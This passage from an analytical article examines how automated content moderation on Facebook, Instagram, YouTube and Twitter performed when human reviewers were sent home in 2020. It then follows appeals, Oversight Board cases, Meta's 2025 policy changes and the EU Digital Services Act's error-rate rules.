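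Child exploitation fits the pattern less well, because Facebook's count rose by 10% while Instagram's fell by half. Rosen reported a fall in this category only for Instagram and did not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that Facebook already had a larger store of known images to match against.

### The pandemic and the new detection tools

Sending reviewers home cannot explain the whole fall in the amount of suicide and self-injury content Facebook acted on. Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, and the count had already dropped by two-thirds before the second quarter of 2020 began. Even if Facebook had acted on no such posts after it began sending reviewers home in mid-March, the first-quarter count would have been less than a fifth below its usual level. Something else must have caused most of the earlier fall. The count was also volatile,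 since it had been only 2.5 million in the third quarter of 2019.

Part of the second-quarter fall came from posts that the software had acted on but put in the wrong category. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), a log kept by Facebook's parent company, records that some posts classed as violent and graphic content in 2020 belonged under suicide and self-injury. Meta discovered this after it regained some reviewers in early September, and it changed the 2020 counts for both Facebook and Instagram. The log does not give the new figures.

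Adding the two categories together avoids this problem. On Instagram the combined count fell 18%, from 4.1 million to about 3.4 million, a much smaller drop than the 79% for suicide and self-injury alone. On Facebook it fell 41%, from 27.1 million to 16.0 million. That is still a large drop, although a decrease in violent material on the site would also have produced it.

Instagram's later figures support the idea that reviewers mattered. Quartz (2021) reported that actions on suicide and self-injury content rose from 1.3 million earlier to 3.4 million in the last quarter of 2020, as review capacity returned. But Facebook had also widened its rules in the autumn to cover more kinds of graphic self-harm content, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the returning reviewers. At a company briefing, Facebook policy manager Varun Reddy acknowledged that the AI's effectiveness had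 changed over time because it had fewer human decisions to learn from.

By contrast, Facebook acted on more hate speech, mainly because of new tools. Rosen credited better automatic detection in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and English in the first quarter of 2020, and in English, Spanish and Burmese in the second. The timing partly supports him, because the count was already rising strongly before most reviewers had left, from 7 million and 5.7 million posts in the last two quarters of 2019.

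The share of posts that software found first rose from 88.8% in the first quarter to 94.5% in the second. Facebook found the rest through user reports, about 1.1 million posts in the first quarter and 1.2 million in the second. Software therefore accounted for nearly all of the extra 12.9 million.

The absence of reviewers could still have contributed if software acted alone on doubtful posts that a person would have cleared. Facebook did not publish how many hate speech removals no person had checked, and the digital rights group EFF complained that it did not explain how people supervised the software. The counts also cannot show whether users were seeing less hate speech, because Facebook was not yet publishing an estimate of how common it was.

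That autumn Facebook stopped counting "cruel and insensitive" posts as hate speech, and revised its hate speech totals for the previous three quarters too. The 9.6 and 22.5 million are the original figures, but the comparison between them probably still holds, since Facebook applied the change to both quarters.

### Zero appeals on Instagram

YouTube's appeal figures at least give a minimum for the number of mistaken removals, but Facebook's are almost no help in estimating it. Facebook reported no appeals on Instagram for the second quarter of 2020 and very few on Facebook itself.

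Users continued to object to decisions. Rosen wrote that the company could not always offer appeals, but that people could still say they disagreed with a decision. According to Meta's log, the company did not count these objections as appeals between the first quarter of 2020 and the first quarter of 2022, because it did not promise a second review. A zero in the table therefore reflects this counting rule, and the number of objections is missing.

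It is also unclear how many of the objections Facebook acted on. Gizmodo quotes a July statement in which the company told users that "we likely won't review content a second time". In August, Rosen wrote that Facebook had reviewed many of the objections and restored content where appropriate. Both statements may be true if the company had more reviewers by August, but neither included a number.

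EFF compared how many posts Instagram restored before and after appeals stopped. In the first quarter, Instagram restored 16,200 items in the child nudity and exploitation category after appeals, out of about a million. In the second, it restored 10 out of 479,400. If users had been able to appeal as often and as successfully as before, Instagram would have restored about 7,800 more. Restorations of supposed terrorist content fell from 690 to 70, although Instagram took action on only 12% fewer posts. Meta later adjusted the Instagram restoration counts for both quarters, partly because of a fault in the data behind the August report. It described the changes as minimal in most categories, but a figure as small as 10 may not be exact.

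Facebook, by contrast, restored 533,000 posts that it had taken down as terrorist content, up from 199,200 in the first quarter. Gizmodo found no sign that appeals had prompted any of these restorations. EFF took the gap between the two platforms as evidence that posts come back where users can appeal, but its own figures don't support this, because Facebook's restorations apparently had nothing to do with appeals. Facebook probably found the mistakes another way, perhaps by correcting one bad entry in a list of banned images and restoring everything that had matched it.

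The 533,000 restored posts equal 6.1% of the 8.7 million that Facebook acted on as terrorist content, though it may have removed some of the restored posts in an earlier quarter. For organised hate groups, it restored 135,000 of 4 million, or 3.4%. Both rates are well above YouTube's lower bound of 1.4%. This doesn't mean that Facebook's software was worse, because Facebook counted mistakes it found itself, which tends to turn up more errors, while YouTube counted only those that owners complained about.

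### The prevalence figures that Facebook did not calculate

Facebook's best measure of what its moderation misses is prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of violating content. A prevalence of 0.07% means that 7 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. Removal counts cannot replace prevalence because they can fall for different reasons. The amount of violent and graphic content Facebook acted on fell from 25.4 million to 15.1 million pieces, which might mean that people posted less of it or that Facebook missed more of it. Prevalence would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

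Facebook calculated no second-quarter prevalence for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity and sexual activity because it put removals ahead of measurement. Estimating prevalence takes a lot of labour because people have to label a random sample of views, very few of which are violations. With a simple random sample, estimating a rate of 0.07% to within a tenth of its value would take about 1.96² / (0.0007 × 0.1²), or 550,000 labelled views. Sampling suspicious posts more heavily would cut this number, but labelling would still take scarce reviewers away from removals.

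Facebook resumed publishing the figure for the third quarter. It first estimated that violent and graphic content made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views, then raised the estimate to about 0.07% three months later. A correction of that size could easily hide a real change between quarters, so the effect of the missing reviewers might have been unclear even with estimates for every quarter. Rosen promised that an independent audit of the company's figures would begin in 2021.

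### Evidence from outside the companies

Outsiders could see far less than the companies, but they did not depend on the companies' own classifications. Digitális Szabadság's *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (October 2020) reported that platforms had closed scores of Syrian activists' accounts overnight, often with no right of appeal. The activists had used social media to document possible war crimes, and WITNESS had feared such closures in the spring. Examples like this show that the software made serious mistakes, but not how often.

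In principle, the sudden departure of reviewers was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one thing and lets them compare before and after. No academic study seems to have used it with the platforms' internal records, and the public figures would be a poor substitute. The three largest platforms changed their methods on the same day, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and their users' behaviour was changing at the same time. Comparing categories within one platform would not work well either. For example, Facebook's filing errors account for part of the difference between Instagram's 79% fall in suicide and self-injury content and its 11% rise in violent content.

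The European Commission's hate speech monitoring allows a rough comparison of moderation before the pandemic and during it. In each round, charities across the EU reported posts they considered illegal and recorded how the platforms responded. In late 2019 the companies assessed 90% of reports within 24 hours and removed 71% of the posts. In the next round, in spring 2021, they assessed 81% within 24 hours and removed about 63%. The drop fits with a loss of review capacity, but the two rounds are more than a year apart, the charities chose which posts to report, and no round covered the spring of 2020.

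The most detailed test in those months came from France. It is also one of the few sources of evidence about Twitter, which by October had still published no removal figures for 2020. For *La Haine en ligne se propage pendant le confinement* (2020), the Jewish students' union UEJF and the campaign groups SOS Racisme and SOS Homophobie searched Twitter for a list of common insults, and lawyers helped them discard tweets that were not clearly illegal. They reported 1,110 of the remaining tweets to Twitter and checked each one three to five days later. Twitter had removed 126 of them, or 11.4%.

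The file's separate counts for racist, antisemitic and homophobic tweets add up to 1,222, not 1,110, and one caption names the wrong category. But these errors hardly affect the main result, since 127 removals out of 1,222 would still be only 10.4%.

The groups also reported 78 posts on Facebook, which removed 53 of them (68%). They found these posts by hand instead of by keyword search, so the posts may have been more blatant. With so few posts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The groups could not test YouTube because a reported comment there disappears for the person who reported it but stays visible to everyone else, which made removals hard to confirm.

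Twitter's poor response was almost certainly not mainly due to its reviewers being at home. Business Insider's *Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube are being sued in France* describes a similar test that the same groups ran in 2016. Of 586 posts, Twitter deleted 4% of those on its platform, YouTube 7% and Facebook 34%. Twitter and Facebook both did better in the lockdown. However, the selection of posts was different, and both companies had come under a lot of pressure to improve in between, so Twitter might have removed more than 11.4% with a full staff. Nobody ran the test in February 2020, so there is no result from just before the lockdown to compare.

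The groups also claimed that hateful tweets increased by 43% during lockdown. Their searches found 3,278 between 5 February and 16 March and 4,715 between 17 March and 27 April. They did not adjust for the total number of French tweets, which may well have risen while people were stuck at home. If their software found only tweets that were still online, the earlier count would also be missing more tweets that had since been deleted. The increase could be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the removal test.

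The groups took Twitter to court in May 2020 to find out how it moderated French content. In July 2021 a Paris court ordered the company to disclose the number, nationality, location and languages of its moderators for the French version of the site, along with documents on the money and staff it devoted to fighting hate speech. Arab News' *French court orders Twitter to reveal anti-hate speech efforts* reported that the company had two months to comply.

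Twitter appealed, arguing that no statute obliged it to disclose this information. According to a summary by the legal database CYRILLA, the appeal court held that the groups were entitled to the information so that they could decide whether to sue Twitter for failing to remove hate speech promptly. DW's *Twitter loses French court battle over hate speech* (2022) reported that the court upheld the order in full on 20 January 2022 and awarded €1,500 to each of the six groups that had by then joined the case.

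The ruling would have given the groups a count of the people who were supposed to read their reports, but it did not settle whether Twitter had moderated badly in the spring of 2020. In Bloomberg's *Twitter Still Won't Say How It Fights Hate Speech in France* (2022), the groups' lawyer said they might ask a court to impose daily fines if Twitter did not produce the information. The only number Twitter had offered was about 1,900 moderators worldwide.

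## Human review and appeals after 2020

Facebook sent its contract reviewers home in March 2020 "until further notice". Neither Facebook nor YouTube set a date for returning to normal moderation, and reviewers came back in stages that outsiders could only partly follow.

### Reviewers return

In September 2020, YouTube announced that it was using more human moderators again because its software had been too quick to remove videos during lockdown, Barker and Murphy (2020) reported in the Financial Times article *YouTube reverts to human moderators in fight against misinformation*. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the newspaper that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that the company had chosen to err on the side of protecting users.

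According to Tubefilter, Mohan said hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment need the judgement of trained people. YouTube had knowingly accepted lower accuracy in different areas, child safety and violent extremism, so the returning reviewers may not have gone where the software was making most of its extra mistakes. Tubefilter also asked how many reviewers YouTube had sent home, how many were back and when the rest would return, but its article includes no answer.

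YouTube reported removing 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, about 7.9 million in the third and about 9.3 million in the fourth, which was close to the 9 million of spring 2019. The third-quarter drop of nearly a third is consistent with people again clearing doubtful videos before the software deleted them, but a change in what people uploaded could also have caused it.

Facebook regained some reviewers in early September. By October some contractors were back at an office in Austin, Texas, where one tested positive for the coronavirus within days, according to a report by The Intercept that Michigan Public (2020) summarised. Facebook had told its own employees that they could work from home until July 2021.

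Appeals resumed more slowly. In February 2021 the company said that reviewers handled most appeals, but that it still made exceptions when the pandemic left it short of staff. It started counting users' objections as appeals again only in 2022.

### The moderators' letter

In November 2020 a group of Facebook moderators gave their own account of the spring in *Open letter from content moderators re* (2020). Foxglove, a law firm that represents moderators, organised the letter. More than 80 people signed it by name, including some full-time Facebook employees, and another 248 moderators signed anonymously.

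The signatories wrote that Facebook had tried to replace their work with software and failed. Managers had told them that some kinds of material, such as graphic violence and child abuse, should no longer appear in their review tool. But the software "wasn't up to the job". They wrote that it removed important speech, left up risky material such as posts about self-harm, and could not spot satire or tell journalism from disinformation.

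The letter gives no counts or examples of either kind of mistake, and it cites only a press article for the failure. The signatories were asking for better pay and conditions, which gave them a reason to stress how much Facebook needed them. Still, few people were better placed to notice what the software missed, and the claim about self-harm is consistent with that spring's fall in the number of self-harm posts Facebook acted on.

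Their point about child abuse is harder to interpret. Facebook had moved that work from contractors to its own employees in March, so contractors would have seen less of it whether software or employees were reviewing it. They also complain in the letter that managers raised the targets of moderators who worked on child abuse, which suggests that people were still reviewing a good deal of it.

Facebook announced the change in March but not its scale, so the accusation that it ran this "live experiment" without informing the public is only partly fair.

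In their letter, the moderators argued that Facebook's order to return to the office showed that automation had failed. Facebook excused people with a doctor's note about their own health, but not those who lived with a vulnerable relative. The moderators asked for hazard pay of 1.5 times their usual wage for high-risk work in the office, and for Facebook to employ them directly. They also proposed doing all but the most sensitive work, such as reviewing criminal content, from home. This would have protected the platform as well as its staff, because Facebook would have lost far fewer reviewers the next time an office closed.

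### The breast cancer post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, a breast cancer campaign, and an automated system wrongly removed it. The removal led to *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, one of the first decisions of the Oversight Board, an outside panel that Facebook created to rule on disputed removals.

The post's picture contained eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's rules generally prohibited such images but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. A classifier trained to find nudity in photographs detected and removed the post without human involvement.

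When the user appealed, Facebook did not promise that a person would review every appeal. The Board was not certain that anyone had looked at the post, and wrote that it had been removed "potentially without human review or appeal". Facebook argued that the Board should consider the outcome and not whether a machine or a person had reached it.

The company discovered its mistake only after the Board selected the case. It restored the post in early December, more than a month after the campaign had ended, then asked the Board to drop the case because the two sides no longer disagreed. The Board refused, reasoning that if Facebook could end a case by correcting the error at that point, the Board would become one more stage of the company's internal appeals.

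The two sides also disagreed about the cause. The Board said the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese on the image. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, replied in February 2021 that its models did take account of text in images, but that people posting prohibited nudity sometimes added "breast cancer" to confuse the software, so it could not simply exempt posts containing those words. Awareness posts were also very rare compared with prohibited nudity, so the model had few examples to learn from.

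Facebook added that it typically let software remove posts only when it was at least as accurate as reviewers. Software can meet that standard and still fail completely on a rare kind of post. Suppose a million nude photographs reach the system, and 1,000 of them are awareness posts. Software that removes all million is right 99.9% of the time, but it wrongly removes every awareness post. Reviewers who judge 99.5% of each kind correctly make 5,000 mistakes, five times as many, but they remove only five awareness posts.

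On 28 January 2021 the Board overturned the removal. The ruling was binding, but the Board's broader recommendations were not. It asked Facebook to tell users when software had made a decision and to let them appeal nudity removals to a person. It also asked Facebook to continuously audit a representative sample of automatic removals, and to publish how many such removals each rule produced and what share people later reversed. The audit and the published figures would have supplied much of the information missing from the 2020 record. The Board added that Facebook should not carry out these recommendations in ways that harmed moderators' health during the pandemic.

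### What changed, and what Meta declined

Meta rewrote Instagram's guidelines to mention breast cancer awareness, and in July 2021 it introduced software that better recognised the subject from text. Meta reports in *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* that in 30 days of February and March 2023 the software sent reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) gives 1,000 posts for about four weeks from 21 March 2023. The periods overlap by a week, but the first figure is about 83 posts a day and the second about 34, and nobody has explained the difference.

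Both figures count posts that reached a human reviewer, so neither is an error rate. They don't show how many of those posts the reviewers left up or how many legitimate posts the software continued to remove.

Similar mistakes continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024) describes an animated video from April 2014 that showed women how to check for lumps. Fewer than 500 people had seen it when Meta removed it nine years later, for reasons the Board could not establish. In October and November 2024 Meta removed 15 more awareness posts, from 11 countries, including drawings of symptoms and pictures of mastectomy scars. Fifteen people appealed to Meta without success, but it restored all the posts once the Board asked about them. The Board chooses such cases because Meta has already admitted a mistake, so they do not measure how common the mistakes are.

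Meta declined the recommendation on human appeals. It told the Oversight Board in 2021 that a reviewer would look at every nudity appeal "except in cases where we have capacity constraints related to COVID-19". When the Board quoted this commitment in 2025, the exception covered "capacity constraints" without mentioning the pandemic. Either the Board had shortened the quotation or Meta had widened the exception to cover any shortage of staff.

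Meta described the audit as something it already did but published nothing to show this. By 2025 the Board considered that Meta had not addressed the recommendation.

### Whether automation became permanent

Some people warned in March 2020 that the emergency measures might outlast the emergency. Campaigners at WITNESS worried that the wrongful removals of that month were "just the beginning", although they did not predict that the measures would be permanent. *Coronavirus and the frailness of platform governance* (Magalhães and Katzenbach, 2020) came closer to that prediction. It described, as one bad possibility among several, that companies might use the crisis to "normalise money-saving solutions" and pass off the resulting mistakes as minor.

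YouTube and Facebook both brought reviewers back within a year, so the warning was wrong in its simplest form, but a slower shift towards software is harder to rule out. Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios, and 98.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026). Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026) puts total removals for that later quarter at 11.15 million, only 2% below the record of spring 2020. Users were the first to flag 123,855 of them.

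These figures are weaker evidence of a lasting effect than they look. The rise began before the pandemic. According to the counts Google first published, software found 81% of removed videos at the end of 2017 and 88% in the second quarter of 2018, though the 2017 count wrongly included some copyright removals. First detection also does not show who made the decision, because a person may still review a video that software has flagged, and YouTube says it continues to use reviewers where context matters. The kinds of violation have changed too. Child safety accounted for about a third of removals in the second quarter of 2020 and 68% in the same quarter of 2026, so two nearly equal totals contain quite different videos.

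Appeals are a better test, because Google says that a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision considers each one. YouTube reported to the state of California that it removed 8,115,659 videos between July and September 2023 and reinstated 26,483 after appeals. That is 0.33 reinstatements per 100 removals, less than a quarter of the emergency rate of 1.41 in the second quarter of 2020. YouTube had first published 31,183 reinstatements, then cut the number by 15% after finding a fault in its reporting system. The rate for the undated quarter on Google's appeals page, 0.76, is also well below the emergency rate. The emergency rate therefore did not last, but the two later rates are too far apart to show a trend.

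Some creators doubt that people read their appeals. In autumn 2026 YouTube deleted the channel of j0nathan, a French streamer with about 190,000 subscribers and more than 3,000 videos, over scenes from a horror game. He said software seemed to have handled his appeals. YouTube restored the channel on 13 October, after nearly three weeks and much press attention, and confirmed that he had broken no rule, according to the Russian games site PlayGround.ru (2026). His impression is weak evidence of how YouTube reviewed them, but the reversal shows that the appeals had failed to correct a mistake.

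### Meta's higher cutoff and the staff cuts of 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence before its software removed a post, the opposite of the change platforms made in 2020. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that automated searches would concentrate on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would generally wait until a user reported the post.

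Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten of the millions of posts Meta removed each day in December 2024 may have broken no rule, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta had been much less open about its errors in the figures it published about 2020. Kaplan also promised more staff for appeals and said Meta had begun using language models as a second check on some posts before acting.

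The company later reported that it had roughly halved mistaken removals in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. A higher cutoff can reduce mistakes partly because the platform removes less content. For example, if a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 700 with 75, it halves its mistakes, but the share of its removals that are correct rises only from 85% to 89%.

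More content that broke the rules would also stay up. On Facebook, the estimated share of views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% over the same period, and the share that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increase in violent and graphic content partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to people sharing more of it. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated its precision at above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram.

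Meta and TikTok both cut moderators at some sites in 2025. Telus, a contractor that reviewed posts for Meta in Barcelona, moved to lay off about 2,000 people that spring, and Meta said it was shifting the work to other sites. In August TikTok put several hundred moderation jobs in Britain at risk as it concentrated the work in fewer places and used more AI. It said software already made more than 85% of its removals. Its moderators in Berlin had gone on strike in July over a similar plan.

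The companies did not present any of this as a continuation of what they had done in 2020. Kaplan blamed Meta's excessive removals on years of social and political pressure. His predecessor, Nick Clegg, did mention the pandemic when he said at a December 2024 press briefing that Meta had overdone its removals somewhat, but he was talking about the strictness of its rules on COVID-19 content, not the absence of reviewers. The cuts at TikTok and the 2020 closures both involved automation, but that does not show that the closures led to the cuts.

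### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union addressed two of the Oversight Board's concerns in the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. When the European Commission proposed the act in December 2020, it cited the coronavirus crisis as evidence of how much people depended on digital services, a much more general connection to the pandemic than the loss of reviewers.

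Article 20 gives users a right to complain to the platform about a removal. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. It makes no exception for a shortage of reviewers, as Meta's reply to the Board did. If a shortage like that of March 2020 happened again, a platform could delay European appeals for a while, provided it still handled them in a timely way, but it could not leave them to software alone. How much this protects users depends on what counts as supervision. A lenient regulator might accept one person checking a sample of automated decisions, whereas the Board had asked for a person to review each appeal.

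Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. The most experience so far comes from Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. According to Diena.lt's *ES*, a Lithuanian article on the centre's first transparency report, it received almost 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. More than 3,300 fell within its remit, and it had decided about 1,500 of them. YouTube sent the centre no content, so it could decide only 29 of the 343 eligible disputes about that platform.

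When a platform withholds the disputed post, the centre often decides in the user's favour. This is a sensible way to discourage platforms from withholding evidence, but it means the share of decisions overturned cannot be used to estimate how often platforms are wrong.

### Comparing error rates

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe their use of automated moderation in their transparency reports and to include indicators of the software's accuracy and "possible rate of error". The largest platforms must also break these indicators down by official EU language, which could expose a classifier that works well in English but badly in Portuguese.

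The article does not say how to measure the error rate, however. A platform could report the share of automatic removals that it later reversed, or have people check a random sample. These methods can give very different answers for the same software. The figures that YouTube and Meta have published outside these reports show how wide the gap can be, although they cover all removals and not only the automatic ones:

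| Platform and period | Published or implied error rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, July to September 2023 | 0.33% | Removals reversed after an appeal |
| YouTube, undated quarter | 0.76% | Removals reversed after an appeal |
| Facebook and Instagram, December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Meta's estimate of mistaken removals |
| Facebook, July to September 2025 | Under 10% | Meta's measure of precision |
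| Instagram, July to September 2025 | Under 13% | Meta's measure of precision |

Meta's reported rate for December 2024 was at least 13 times as high as either of YouTube's, but YouTube's figures are minimums, as they were in 2020. If only one wronged owner in ten appealed and won, the true rate behind YouTube's 0.76% would be 7.6%, which is compatible with Facebook's latest figure. The companies also remove different things under different rules, and a platform that deletes a lot of obvious spam can report a low error rate while making many mistakes on difficult posts.

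Platforms' reversal rates are hard to compare, because a platform that makes appealing difficult will reverse fewer removals and appear more accurate. Since July 2025 the Commission has required platforms to collect their data in a common format, which should make it easier to find the same item in two reports. To compare the accuracy of two systems, a regulator would need both companies to have people recheck random samples of automatic removals for each rule and language, which Article 15 does not require.
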